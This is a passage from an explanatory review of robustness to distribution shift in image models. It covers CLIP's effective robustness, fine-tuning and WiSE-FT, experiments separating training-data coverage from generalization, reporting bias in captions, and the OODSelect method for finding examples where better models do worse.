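| ImageNetV2 | 11.9 points | 6.1 points | 1.50 | 1.26 |
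| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0 points | 16.0 points | 3.14 | 1.67 |

CLIP closed about half of the gap on ImageNetV2 and about two thirds of it on ImageNet Sketch. OpenAI reports a reduction of up to 75% across a wider range of models and tests. The other three test sets cover only 200 or 113 categories, so choosing the right one is easier than with ImageNet's 1,000. That is probably a large part of why CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and the higher score does not show that CLIP recognizes embroidered objects more easily than photographed ones.

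The largest of these differences, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. That set was filtered using a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that model trained on the same pictures, so CLIP, which had no part in the filtering, was likely to compare well. The 5.8-point difference on ImageNetV2 is smaller but better evidence, because that set contains the same sort of Flickr photographs as ImageNet, and familiarity with cartoons or odd viewpoints would help little there.

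Some of the old gap was a problem with labels, because a network limited to ImageNet's categories will fail some of these tests however well it recognizes objects. One of the video sets has a category for people, which ImageNet lacks, so testers had been giving ImageNet networks credit for "person" whenever they predicted baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. CLIP accepts category names as text, so its developers could use the test's own names. This raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on that set, by 8.3 on the other video set and by 2.3 on ObjectNet. Averaged over seven natural shifts, the better names added about 5 points of effective robustness, nearly all of it from the two video sets.

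CLIP still had clear weaknesses. It had learned to read printed text fairly well, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, while people score 99.75%. OpenAI describes this as poor generalization to images that the pretraining data do not cover. CLIP did only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was. Its answers could also depend on the wording of the category sentences.

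The scores in the tables date from 2021, and the same family now includes newer models such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both from 2025. The comparison is therefore best read as a measure of the effect of a change in training at a fixed level of ordinary accuracy. It is a poor guide to how well the best image models do today.

The result matters most for the strictest version of the brittleness claim. To refute that version, a model must beat the trend on several natural shifts without having been trained on similar pictures. CLIP clearly beats the trend on several natural shifts, but whether it does so without having been trained on similar pictures depends on what was in its training data.

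It is also unclear how far the result bears on Mitchell's forecast about deeper networks and larger datasets "alone", because CLIP differed from earlier models in much more than size. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* examined five possible causes of the gain (the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the matching task) and attributed it to the data. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), models trained by CLIP's method on any of six broader collections were robust, but those trained by the same method on captioned ImageNet pictures showed no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, much like ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

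### What training on ImageNet takes away

OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP could not do this on ImageNet because it had not trained on that dataset. To test the idea, CLIP's developers left its image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using the ImageNet training photographs.

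Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years by other means. Hardly any of that improvement carried over to data from other distributions.

| Test set | Change after training on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| Video frames (YouTube-BB) | +0.6 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
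| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell by about one point on average. Since the line slopes upwards, a model that gains 9.2 points of ordinary accuracy should gain on the shifted sets as well. CLIP's shifted accuracy instead stayed roughly level while its ordinary accuracy rose, which moved it sideways on the plot, back towards the line, and removed most of its effective robustness.

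The likely reason is that training on ImageNet rewards any cue that separates ImageNet's categories in ImageNet's photographs, whether or not the cue works elsewhere. A classifier trained on ImageNet's banana pictures can pick up the habits of the people who chose them, which are not available to a classifier built from the words "a photo of a banana". The one large gain fits this explanation, because it came on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet. However, CLIP's developers said they could not confidently answer whether the 9.2 points came from spurious correlations. They also pointed out that zero-shot models can still rely on spurious correlations that their pretraining data and the test happen to share.

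Effective robustness shrank gradually as the developers trained classifiers on more labelled ImageNet photographs, from 1, 2 and 4 per category up to 128, and then on all of them. With 16 per category, the trained classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less accurate on the shifted sets. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because the two classifiers use the same image network and have about the same ImageNet accuracy, and differ only in whether they were trained on ImageNet photographs.

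*Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuning the whole network, a bigger change than training a small classifier on top, reduced the robustness of CLIP models without removing it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report results that agree with this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They pretrained CLIP models on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They measured effective robustness against a line fitted to image-text models as well as ImageNet ones, which sits higher than the usual line and so gives lower scores. The LAION models averaged +6.0 points before fine-tuning and −1.3 after, while models trained only on ImageNet averaged −5.1. Fine-tuning therefore cut the LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models from 11.1 points to 3.8.

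A method called WiSE-FT gets some of the robustness back by averaging two networks, the pretrained one and its fine-tuned version. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained network's parameters and θ₁ for the same parameters after fine-tuning, the new network has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. Each parameter of the new network is a compromise between its old value and its new one. The averaging takes no further training, and the result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals. Shi and colleagues applied both ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT to their LAION models. The figures below are effective robustness in points, with ImageNet as the ordinary test.

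| Shifted test | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| ObjectNet | −4.1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.5 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.5 | 16.8 |
| Average | −1.3 | 8.3 |

Most of the benefit from WiSE-FT is on drawings and other renditions. For models pretrained on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures, average effective robustness rose only from −1.0 to 3.3. These results show that fine-tuning need not push a model all the way back to the trend line. However, effective robustness can also rise because ordinary accuracy has fallen, so the gains alone are not evidence that WiSE-FT gets more shifted pictures right.

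### Which test counts as ordinary?

Everything above treats ImageNet as the ordinary test, which it is for a network trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet differs somewhat from CLIP's training data, and Shi and colleagues argue that this inflates CLIP's effective robustness. When a model scores a little lower on ImageNet for this reason, the line predicts a lower score on the shifted test, and the model easily exceeds that prediction.

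Shi and colleagues showed the problem by changing the ordinary test. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test for all of them. When they plotted ImageNetV2 scores against ImageNet scores, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models over nearly the whole range, so they looked more robust. They then built an ordinary test from YFCC by matching captions to the names of ImageNet categories and holding the matched pictures out of training. When they plotted the same models' ImageNetV2 scores against their scores on this new test, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

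The effect also appears in classifiers that don't learn from text. When CIFAR-10 is the ordinary test, classifiers trained on ImageNet look 3.9 points more robust than the trend on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. The same classifiers look less robust than ones trained on CIFAR-10 when ImageNet is the ordinary test instead.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each training source. With x and y for a model's accuracies on the two tests, the line becomes a plane:

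β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to the models. Effective robustness is again what remains after the prediction is subtracted:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

In this formula acc₁ and acc₂ are the two ordinary accuracies, and acc_OOD is the shifted one.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, b is −0.5, and two models each score 60% on ImageNet. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 30% on a LAION test, while the second was trained on LAION and scores 60% on that test. The plane predicts that the first model will score about 33% on the shifted data and the second 48%. If the models get those scores, both have zero effective robustness by the new measure, but their effective robustness differs by 15 points by the old one.

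The real results moved in the same direction. The table gives average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in points.

| Training data | Models | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | ImageNet and LAION tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Both, in varying mixtures | 56 | 3.32 | 0.16 |

The average gain of the LAION models disappears, and that of the YFCC models falls from 2.59 points to 0.77. The plane also predicts individual scores far better than the line did. The share of the variation explained rises from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, the line already explained 0.992 of the variation.

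The zeros should be discounted a little, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they scored with it, and a model's accuracy on the LAION test strongly indicates whether it trained on LAION. That would pull the scores somewhat towards zero almost regardless of what caused the robustness. But the mixed models also fall near the plane, although their proportions of the two sources vary widely, and one extra number per model would be unlikely to give so close a fit by chance.

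Models not used in the fitting provide a better check. Shi and colleagues downloaded some LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, a public set of CLIP models.

| Shifted test | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | ImageNet and LAION tests together |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| Average | 22.59 | 1.30 |

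On the sketches, effective robustness falls from 39 points to slightly below zero, which strongly supports the objection. On ImageNet-R, 7.49 points remain. They could be robustness that the second test does not account for, or an error in the plane, which was fitted to models trained on 15 million pairs and may curve beyond the range those models cover. The downloaded models are too few to tell which. The residual is several times larger than anything Taori and colleagues found on new photographs, so it deserves more attention than an average of 1.30 suggests.

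WiSE-FT also keeps part of its advantage under the new measure. Its average for the LAION models falls from 8.3 points to 4.7, compared with 2.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because their measure requires knowing which data a model was trained on, and it is unclear what the training distribution of an average of two networks would be.

The objection changes the explanation for the LAION models' robustness but leaves their accuracy as it was. Someone choosing between two models with equal ImageNet scores should still prefer the one trained on broader data if the pictures will vary. By the new measure, these models do about as well on sketches as their accuracy on pictures from their own training source would predict, and the CLIP method adds nothing further. This is consistent with the finding that CLIP's method gave no robustness when the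 training pictures came from ImageNet. It also means that the second test may discount the robustness that comes from broad training data. If LAION contains many drawings, a test set taken from LAION probably does too, and a model's skill with drawings will count as ordinary accuracy.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure. It requires full knowledge of the training data, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose data are private. It assumes that the two ordinary tests are more similar to each other than to the shifted tests, and it works only for shifts where a linear trend holds. They also acknowledge that it is uncertain whether ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is still a shift for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, a problem that affects the older measure just as much.

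## Broad training data: generalization or coverage

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images can recognize a sketch of a lighthouse for two different reasons. One is generalization, where the model has learned from photographs what lighthouses look like, well enough to recognize one from its outline the first time it sees one. The other is coverage, where the training data included many drawings, some of them of lighthouses, so the sketch is a real shift only for a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from test scores alone, or from the two-test measure of Shi and colleagues, which may count skill with drawings as ordinary accuracy. Instead, they change what the training data contain, train a new CLIP model from scratch, and see which scores fall.

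### Captions, training method or pictures

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) ruled out the other possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time and attributed it to the data. To test the effect of captions fairly, they needed pictures with both captions and category labels, so they made a set from ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had written titles, descriptions and tags. The team recovered this text for 463,622 of the training photographs. A picture labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text names the category in 94% of cases.

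Fang and colleagues then trained the same image network on these pictures in two ways: with the captions and CLIP's matching task, and as an ordinary classifier with the labels. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had learned from 400 million captions, made the caption-trained model more accurate but no more robust.

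They also ran the reverse test, removing the language from training on the YFCC pictures from Flickr, where CLIP's method does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the pictures alone to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, kept the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one, and trained the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had about the same effective robustness.

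The wording of the category sentences did not explain the robustness either. The team tried more than a hundred variations, some with random words around the category name. Effective robustness rose only where accuracy fell, and by no more than mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers would raise it. Several other methods that learn by comparing pictures gave little or no robustness when applied to ImageNet alone.

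That leaves the training images. The argument is weakest in ruling out the number of images, because Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, which shrank training sets but never enlarged them. "The training distribution" is also a broad answer, since it covers the images' subjects, styles and cameras, and how closely they resemble the test images.

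### Mixing sources

If broad data make CLIP robust, data from more sources might make it more robust still. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each. The pairs came from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-image site Shutterstock and two broad web crawls.

All six collections gave the same line on ImageNetV2 but differed on the other tests, and none was best on all of them. The Shutterstock models did best on sketches and the Reddit models on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock and the two crawls were well ahead of the rest. Coverage would produce this kind of pattern, since a stock-picture site sells many illustrations and Reddit users post snapshots of household objects. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

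They then mixed the sources. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION was less robust than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, but more robust than one trained on the worse source. A model trained on all 30 million pairs fell on the same line as the smaller mixture. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

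Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one source. The averaged outputs fell on the same line as a single model trained on both sources. The single model was therefore about as robust as the averaged pair, with no sign of a further gain from training on the two sources together.

More data can still move a model up its line, and the compromise may suit someone who does not know which shift to expect. But the result is evidence against the idea that broader data improves robustness regardless of which images are added. The benefit depended on how the source related to the test, which again suggests that it comes from coverage.

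### Removing the closest images

The simplest form of coverage is a training set that contains the test pictures themselves, or pictures very like them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP was more accurate on sketches that were closer to pictures in LAION, correctly classifying 69% of those with a near-copy there but only 35% of those with no similar picture.

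Sketches with close counterparts may simply be easier, so the team tested the effect of closeness by removing images and retraining. They measured the similarity s of two images as the cosine between the lists of numbers that a CLIP image network produces for them. For each test image tᵢ, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set:

sᵢ = the largest value of s(tᵢ, x) over all ImageNet training images x

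They then deleted every LAION image z for which

s(tᵢ, z) > sᵢ

for at least one test image tᵢ. Suppose the closest ImageNet picture to a particular sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. Any LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is deleted, whether it is a copy of the sketch or a different drawing of a dog. The team also added ImageNet's training images to the LAION data, so that after pruning, the closest training image to each test picture was exactly as close as it is for an ImageNet network.

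To save computation, they started from LAION-200M, a version without duplicates that gives nearly the same accuracy. They pruned separately for each test set and trained a new CLIP model each time.

| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.38 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
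| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Pruning for all six tests at once removed 12.4 million images and lowered accuracy only a little further, to 44.1% on the sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

Close matches should matter most on the sketches. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as the original CLIP model would score about 14% on them, and CLIP scored some 36 points higher. Pruning the close matches removed about 5 of those points, so close matches explain roughly a seventh of the advantage.

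There was little to remove from LAION for the photographic tests, because it is hardly closer to ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 than ImageNet is. Close matches therefore cannot explain why CLIP beats the trend on these tests.

The pruning rule removes only some of the coverage, however. It deletes an image only if that image is closer to a test picture than any ImageNet image is, so a dog drawn in a different manner may survive, and so may most drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured performance on a style absent from training. That would have required a way to recognize every drawing in LAION, and they doubted that anyone could define "drawing" well enough.

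### Removing the drawings

Largely the same team attempted it a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), this time dividing images by texture. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Images with elements of both or neither were labelled ambiguous. One person labelled 19,000 LAION images by these rules, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest.

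At least 7.9% of LAION-200M images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet images. The same classifiers showed that after the earlier pruning for all six tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

For the new experiment, the team set the classifiers to accept only clear cases and discarded the rest, nearly two thirds of LAION-200M. This left 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition. They cleaned the test sets the same way, because these also mixed natural images and renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

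They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size that contained different numbers of renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests. Most of the rendition tests come from DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 categories in six styles, from photographs to rough doodles.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
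| The same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, the model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, scored about 0.4 times as high as the model trained on a random sample, whether the training sets held 4 million images or 57 million. LAION-Natural probably did include the objects themselves, since its model did slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs.

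This is strong evidence that coverage accounts for most of CLIP's accuracy on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further and conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", but their results do not quite support that. An accuracy of 17.8% is poor, but random guessing among 200 or more categories would give less than 1%. Photographs also made drawings easier to learn, since a model that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests.

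Coverage may explain some of the remaining 17.8%. On a separate set of hand-labelled images, about 5% of those the classifier accepted as natural were not. If a few percent of LAION-Natural contains drawn elements, the model trained on it saw more of them than the dataset's name suggests. Relatively few such images can make a large difference, because the random sample did almost as well as the mixtures even though it had only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions, plus an unknown number among its ambiguous images.

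In one mixture, replacing 28% of the natural images with renditions lowered performance on photographs by only about one point and raised it on renditions by 24. For the best overall balance, the paper's main text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition. A figure caption reverses this ratio, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

On photographic shifts, by contrast, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, averaged across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. CLIP's effective robustness on new photographs therefore does not depend on drawings in its training data.

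### Sketches of categories never seen as sketches

The two removal experiments are consistent if CLIP can combine what it knows about styles and objects. After the first pruning, the training data still had photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals, which might be enough for CLIP to recognize a sketched dog. LAION-Natural has almost no sketches of anything. Recognizing objects in new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

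The training sets combined captioned photographs with DomainNet pictures in chosen styles and categories. For a given style, the tests always used the same categories. Training included photographs of those categories, and only the other training material changed.

| Added to the photographs in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles | 30.1% |
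| Sketches of other categories | 27.1% |
| Those four styles and sketches of other categories | 36.9% |
| Those four styles and sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

The first and last rows differ by 24.8 points, which is roughly what CLIP can gain here from direct coverage and related pictures together. It gained 17.4 of those points, or 70%, without training on any sketches of the tested categories, so it learned something about sketches that carried over to those categories.

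The model behind the 36.9% result, however, was trained on clip art, paintings and doodles of the tested categories, so its training data included drawn versions of the objects, though not in this particular style. The sketches of other categories also came from ImageNet-Sketch instead of DomainNet, so the last two rows differ in more than whether the tested categories were present.

Accuracy depended on which other categories the sketches showed. Kempf and colleagues first used sketches of DomainNet categories that were also possible answers in the test. Accuracy was 19.2% when the rest of the training data was photographs and 28.1% when it also included the other styles, both slightly lower than with no sketches at all. This is probably because every sketch in training showed one of a certain group of categories, so a model could learn to assign all sketches to that group and misclassify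 sketches of anything else. When they used sketches of categories that were not possible answers, accuracy rose by 7.9 and 8.8 points.

A little coverage of a style can thus do harm when it ties that style to particular answers. Geirhos and colleagues described the same mechanism for stars and moons, and here it appears in a model trained on captions. The mechanism also helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no general benefit from mixing sources. When Kempf and colleagues added one style at a time, some styles raised accuracy a good deal, while others had almost no effect or lowered it slightly.

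Compositional generalization failed almost completely on DomainNet's rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some categories classified new doodles of those categories with 50.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 1.7% on categories without doodles in training. The researchers suspected that naming the style in half the captions had led the model to represent doodles separately from other pictures. Removing the style names brought the model's final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the categories without doodles in training fell to 0.7%.

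The team then examined the earlier layers of the network. For each category and style, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the answer and the connections between them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and the patterns of connection were less similar. This fits the idea that the model processed doodles through a largely separate route, which works for the categories whose doodles it was trained on but not for the others. The evidence is only correlational, because no one showed that making the model share more neurons and connections across styles raises accuracy.

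### How often a thing appears

Coverage is also a matter of degree, since a category may appear in the training data thousands of times or only a handful. To measure how much this matters, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, estimated how often the concepts in standard tests appeared in five pretraining datasets. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 CLIP and text-to-image models.

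Performance rose with the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of times a concept appears in training, the relation has the form

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where a and b are fitted to the results. Each equal step up in performance then requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Suppose a model is 40% accurate on a concept that it has met 1,000 times, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. It needs 100,000 examples to reach 60% and 10 million to reach 80%.

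Common things may also be easier to recognize, so the relation alone does not show that frequency causes success. But Udandarao and colleagues still found it after they controlled for how similar individual training and test samples were, and again with purely synthetic data. They also built a test of rare concepts, on which models consistently performed poorly. Collecting more of the same web data improves performance on such concepts only slowly.

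### What captions leave out

More data helps even less when people rarely write down the relevant information. Someone posting a picture from a stadium might write "at the game today!" but would rarely mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. They searched LAION's captions for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words described something visible in the picture.

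They also tested models on the same four skills. They gave CLIP models multiple-choice questions, such as whether a mug is on, under, left of or right of a plate. The table compares a small CLIP model with a much larger one, both trained on public data, and with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model whose training data are private.

| Skill | Share of LAION captions | Small CLIP | Large CLIP | o1 | Guessing |
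|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 97.6% | 25.0% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 64.7% | 25.0% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 97.0% | 50.0% |

Counting is the skill that captions express most often and the only one that improved clearly with size. CLIP scored below chance on negation because it tends to ignore the word "not". When it has to choose a true caption of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", it favours the false captions, which name a colour or material the cup has.

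Kamath and colleagues repeated the tests on 32 CLIP models, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs. With more computation, performance on position and time did not improve, and performance on negation improved very slightly. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Translating captions from other languages into English did not solve the problem, which suggests that people leave out the same things whatever language they write in.

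The results in the o1 column rule out a broader conclusion about image-text models, because o1 overcame most of the weakness through something other than a larger CLIP model. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from data and how much from the way the model works. There is some direct evidence that data matter. When the researchers trained an open model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. This gain is modest and leaves most of the gap with the closed models unexplained.

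High scores on ordinary pictures may also overstate how well newer models count. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* tested leading models on altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and found an average counting accuracy of 17.05%. The models apparently answered from what they had learned in training about the usual image, so thorough coverage of the normal case lowered their accuracy on the altered one.

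### How far these experiments reach

Most of the models in these experiments were trained on relatively little data. Kempf and colleagues started from collections of about 0.5 to 10 million photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues used at most 30 million pairs. LAION-Natural has 57 million images, a seventh as many as OpenAI's CLIP training set and less than 1% of the 6.6 billion that Google used for BASIC, another image-text model, as early as 2021.

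The evidence that the results would extend to larger models is that they changed little as the training data grew. Doubling the data in Nguyen and colleagues' mixture did not move its line, and removing drawings caused about the same loss at 4 million images as at 57 million. But that is a 14-fold increase, and BASIC was trained on more than 100 times as many images as the larger set. Photographs also helped the LAION models learn drawings from fewer examples, so a model trained on billions of photographs might need very few drawings.

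For drawings, most of CLIP's gain over the old trend comes from coverage, so the critics' strictest claim holds on those tests. CLIP's advantage on the photographic shifts is a better candidate for real generalization, because it remained when researchers removed the closest matches from the training data and again when they removed the drawings. But neither experiment removed snapshots of household objects from odd angles. LAION presumably contains many of these, and they may prepare a model for ObjectNet. Removing them would require a classifier for unusual viewpoints, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already found the boundaries of photographic test sets harder to define than those of sketches.

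## Failures that average scores hide

A model's accuracy on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 is an average over thousands of pictures, and it can rise while accuracy on some of them falls. Suppose a shifted test has 1,000 photographs of animals. The background still helps in 900 of them, such as a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and misleads in the other 100. Three models rely on the background to different degrees.

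| Model | Ordinary test | Background helps | Background misleads | Whole shifted test | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 59% | 11 points |
| B | 77% | 70% | 40% | 67% | 10 points |
| C | 84% | 80% | 30% | 75% | 9 points |

C is the best model on the whole shifted test, and the gap is narrowing. But A is the best choice for someone whose pictures all have misleading backgrounds. Across the three models, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of +1 with accuracy on the whole shifted test and −1 with accuracy on the misleading pictures alone.

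If m is the share of misleading pictures, each step from one model to the next changes the shifted average by

10 × (1 − m) − 10 × m = 10 × (1 − 2m) points

The average therefore rises as long as misleading pictures make up less than half of the test. If accuracy on the other pictures rose more steeply, the average could still rise with a larger share of misleading ones.

### Searching for the reversed cases

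In real test sets, nobody has marked the examples on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, which looks for these examples using only the record of which models got each example right.

The team first trains hundreds or thousands of different models on the same ordinary data. Let Zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i classifies shifted example j correctly and 0 if it does not, and let sⱼ be 1 if the search selects example j. Model i's accuracy on the selected examples is then

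aᵢ(s) = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

For a chosen number of examples S, the search tries to minimize

corr(a_ID, a(s)) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation, across models, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, for selecting more or fewer than S examples. Because there are too many possible selections to try them all, the search lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values in small steps that lower the total, though it can miss the best selection.

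The team counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest selection they tried that met this threshold.

| Task | Shifted data | Examples | Largest reversed selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal findings in chest X-rays | Another institution | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
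| Tumours in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Animals on wildlife cameras | A new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in several styles (PACS) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is 0.86 over all the shifted images but negative on 55,000 selected ones. The paper's main result puts that negative correlation at −0.60, though a detailed table in the same paper lists −0.46. For smaller selections of 10,000 to 30,000 images, the correlations range from −0.97 to −0.99.

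For the overall average to rise, a better model must gain more than 3.3 points on the remaining 16,433 images for each point it loses on the 55,000 selected images, so the losses must be small compared with the gains. A correlation measures how consistently better models do worse on the selected images, but not how much worse they do.

### Does the search create the reversals?

A search for negative correlations will find some even in random data, because some examples will favour the weaker models by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose its settings, then computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. A pattern due to chance would disappear in these held-out models, but the reversals remained. They also remained, in a weaker form, when the search and the final test used different families of network.

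Random selections kept a strong positive correlation, about 0.85 for most sizes on the X-rays. The correlation also usually stayed positive when the team picked the examples least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, so the reversed examples are not just the most unusual ones.

The remaining control is less convincing. The team selected the examples that models most often got wrong, found correlations mostly near zero, and concluded that OODSelect does not simply find difficult or mislabelled examples. But an example that every model gets wrong cannot show a correlation in either direction. On the X-rays, the correlation for the most-misclassified images fell as low as −0.44. Wrong labels could cause a negative correlation without any spurious cue, because a better model is more likely to detect disease in an X-ray mislabelled as healthy and be marked wrong.

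The shares in the table also overstate how many examples favour the weaker models, because the search can add other examples to a selection. In the animal test above, one could add 90 pictures with helpful backgrounds to the 100 misleading ones. Model A would get 104 of the 190 right, B 103 and C 102, so the correlation would still be −1, even though better models do worse on only 100 of the 190 pictures.

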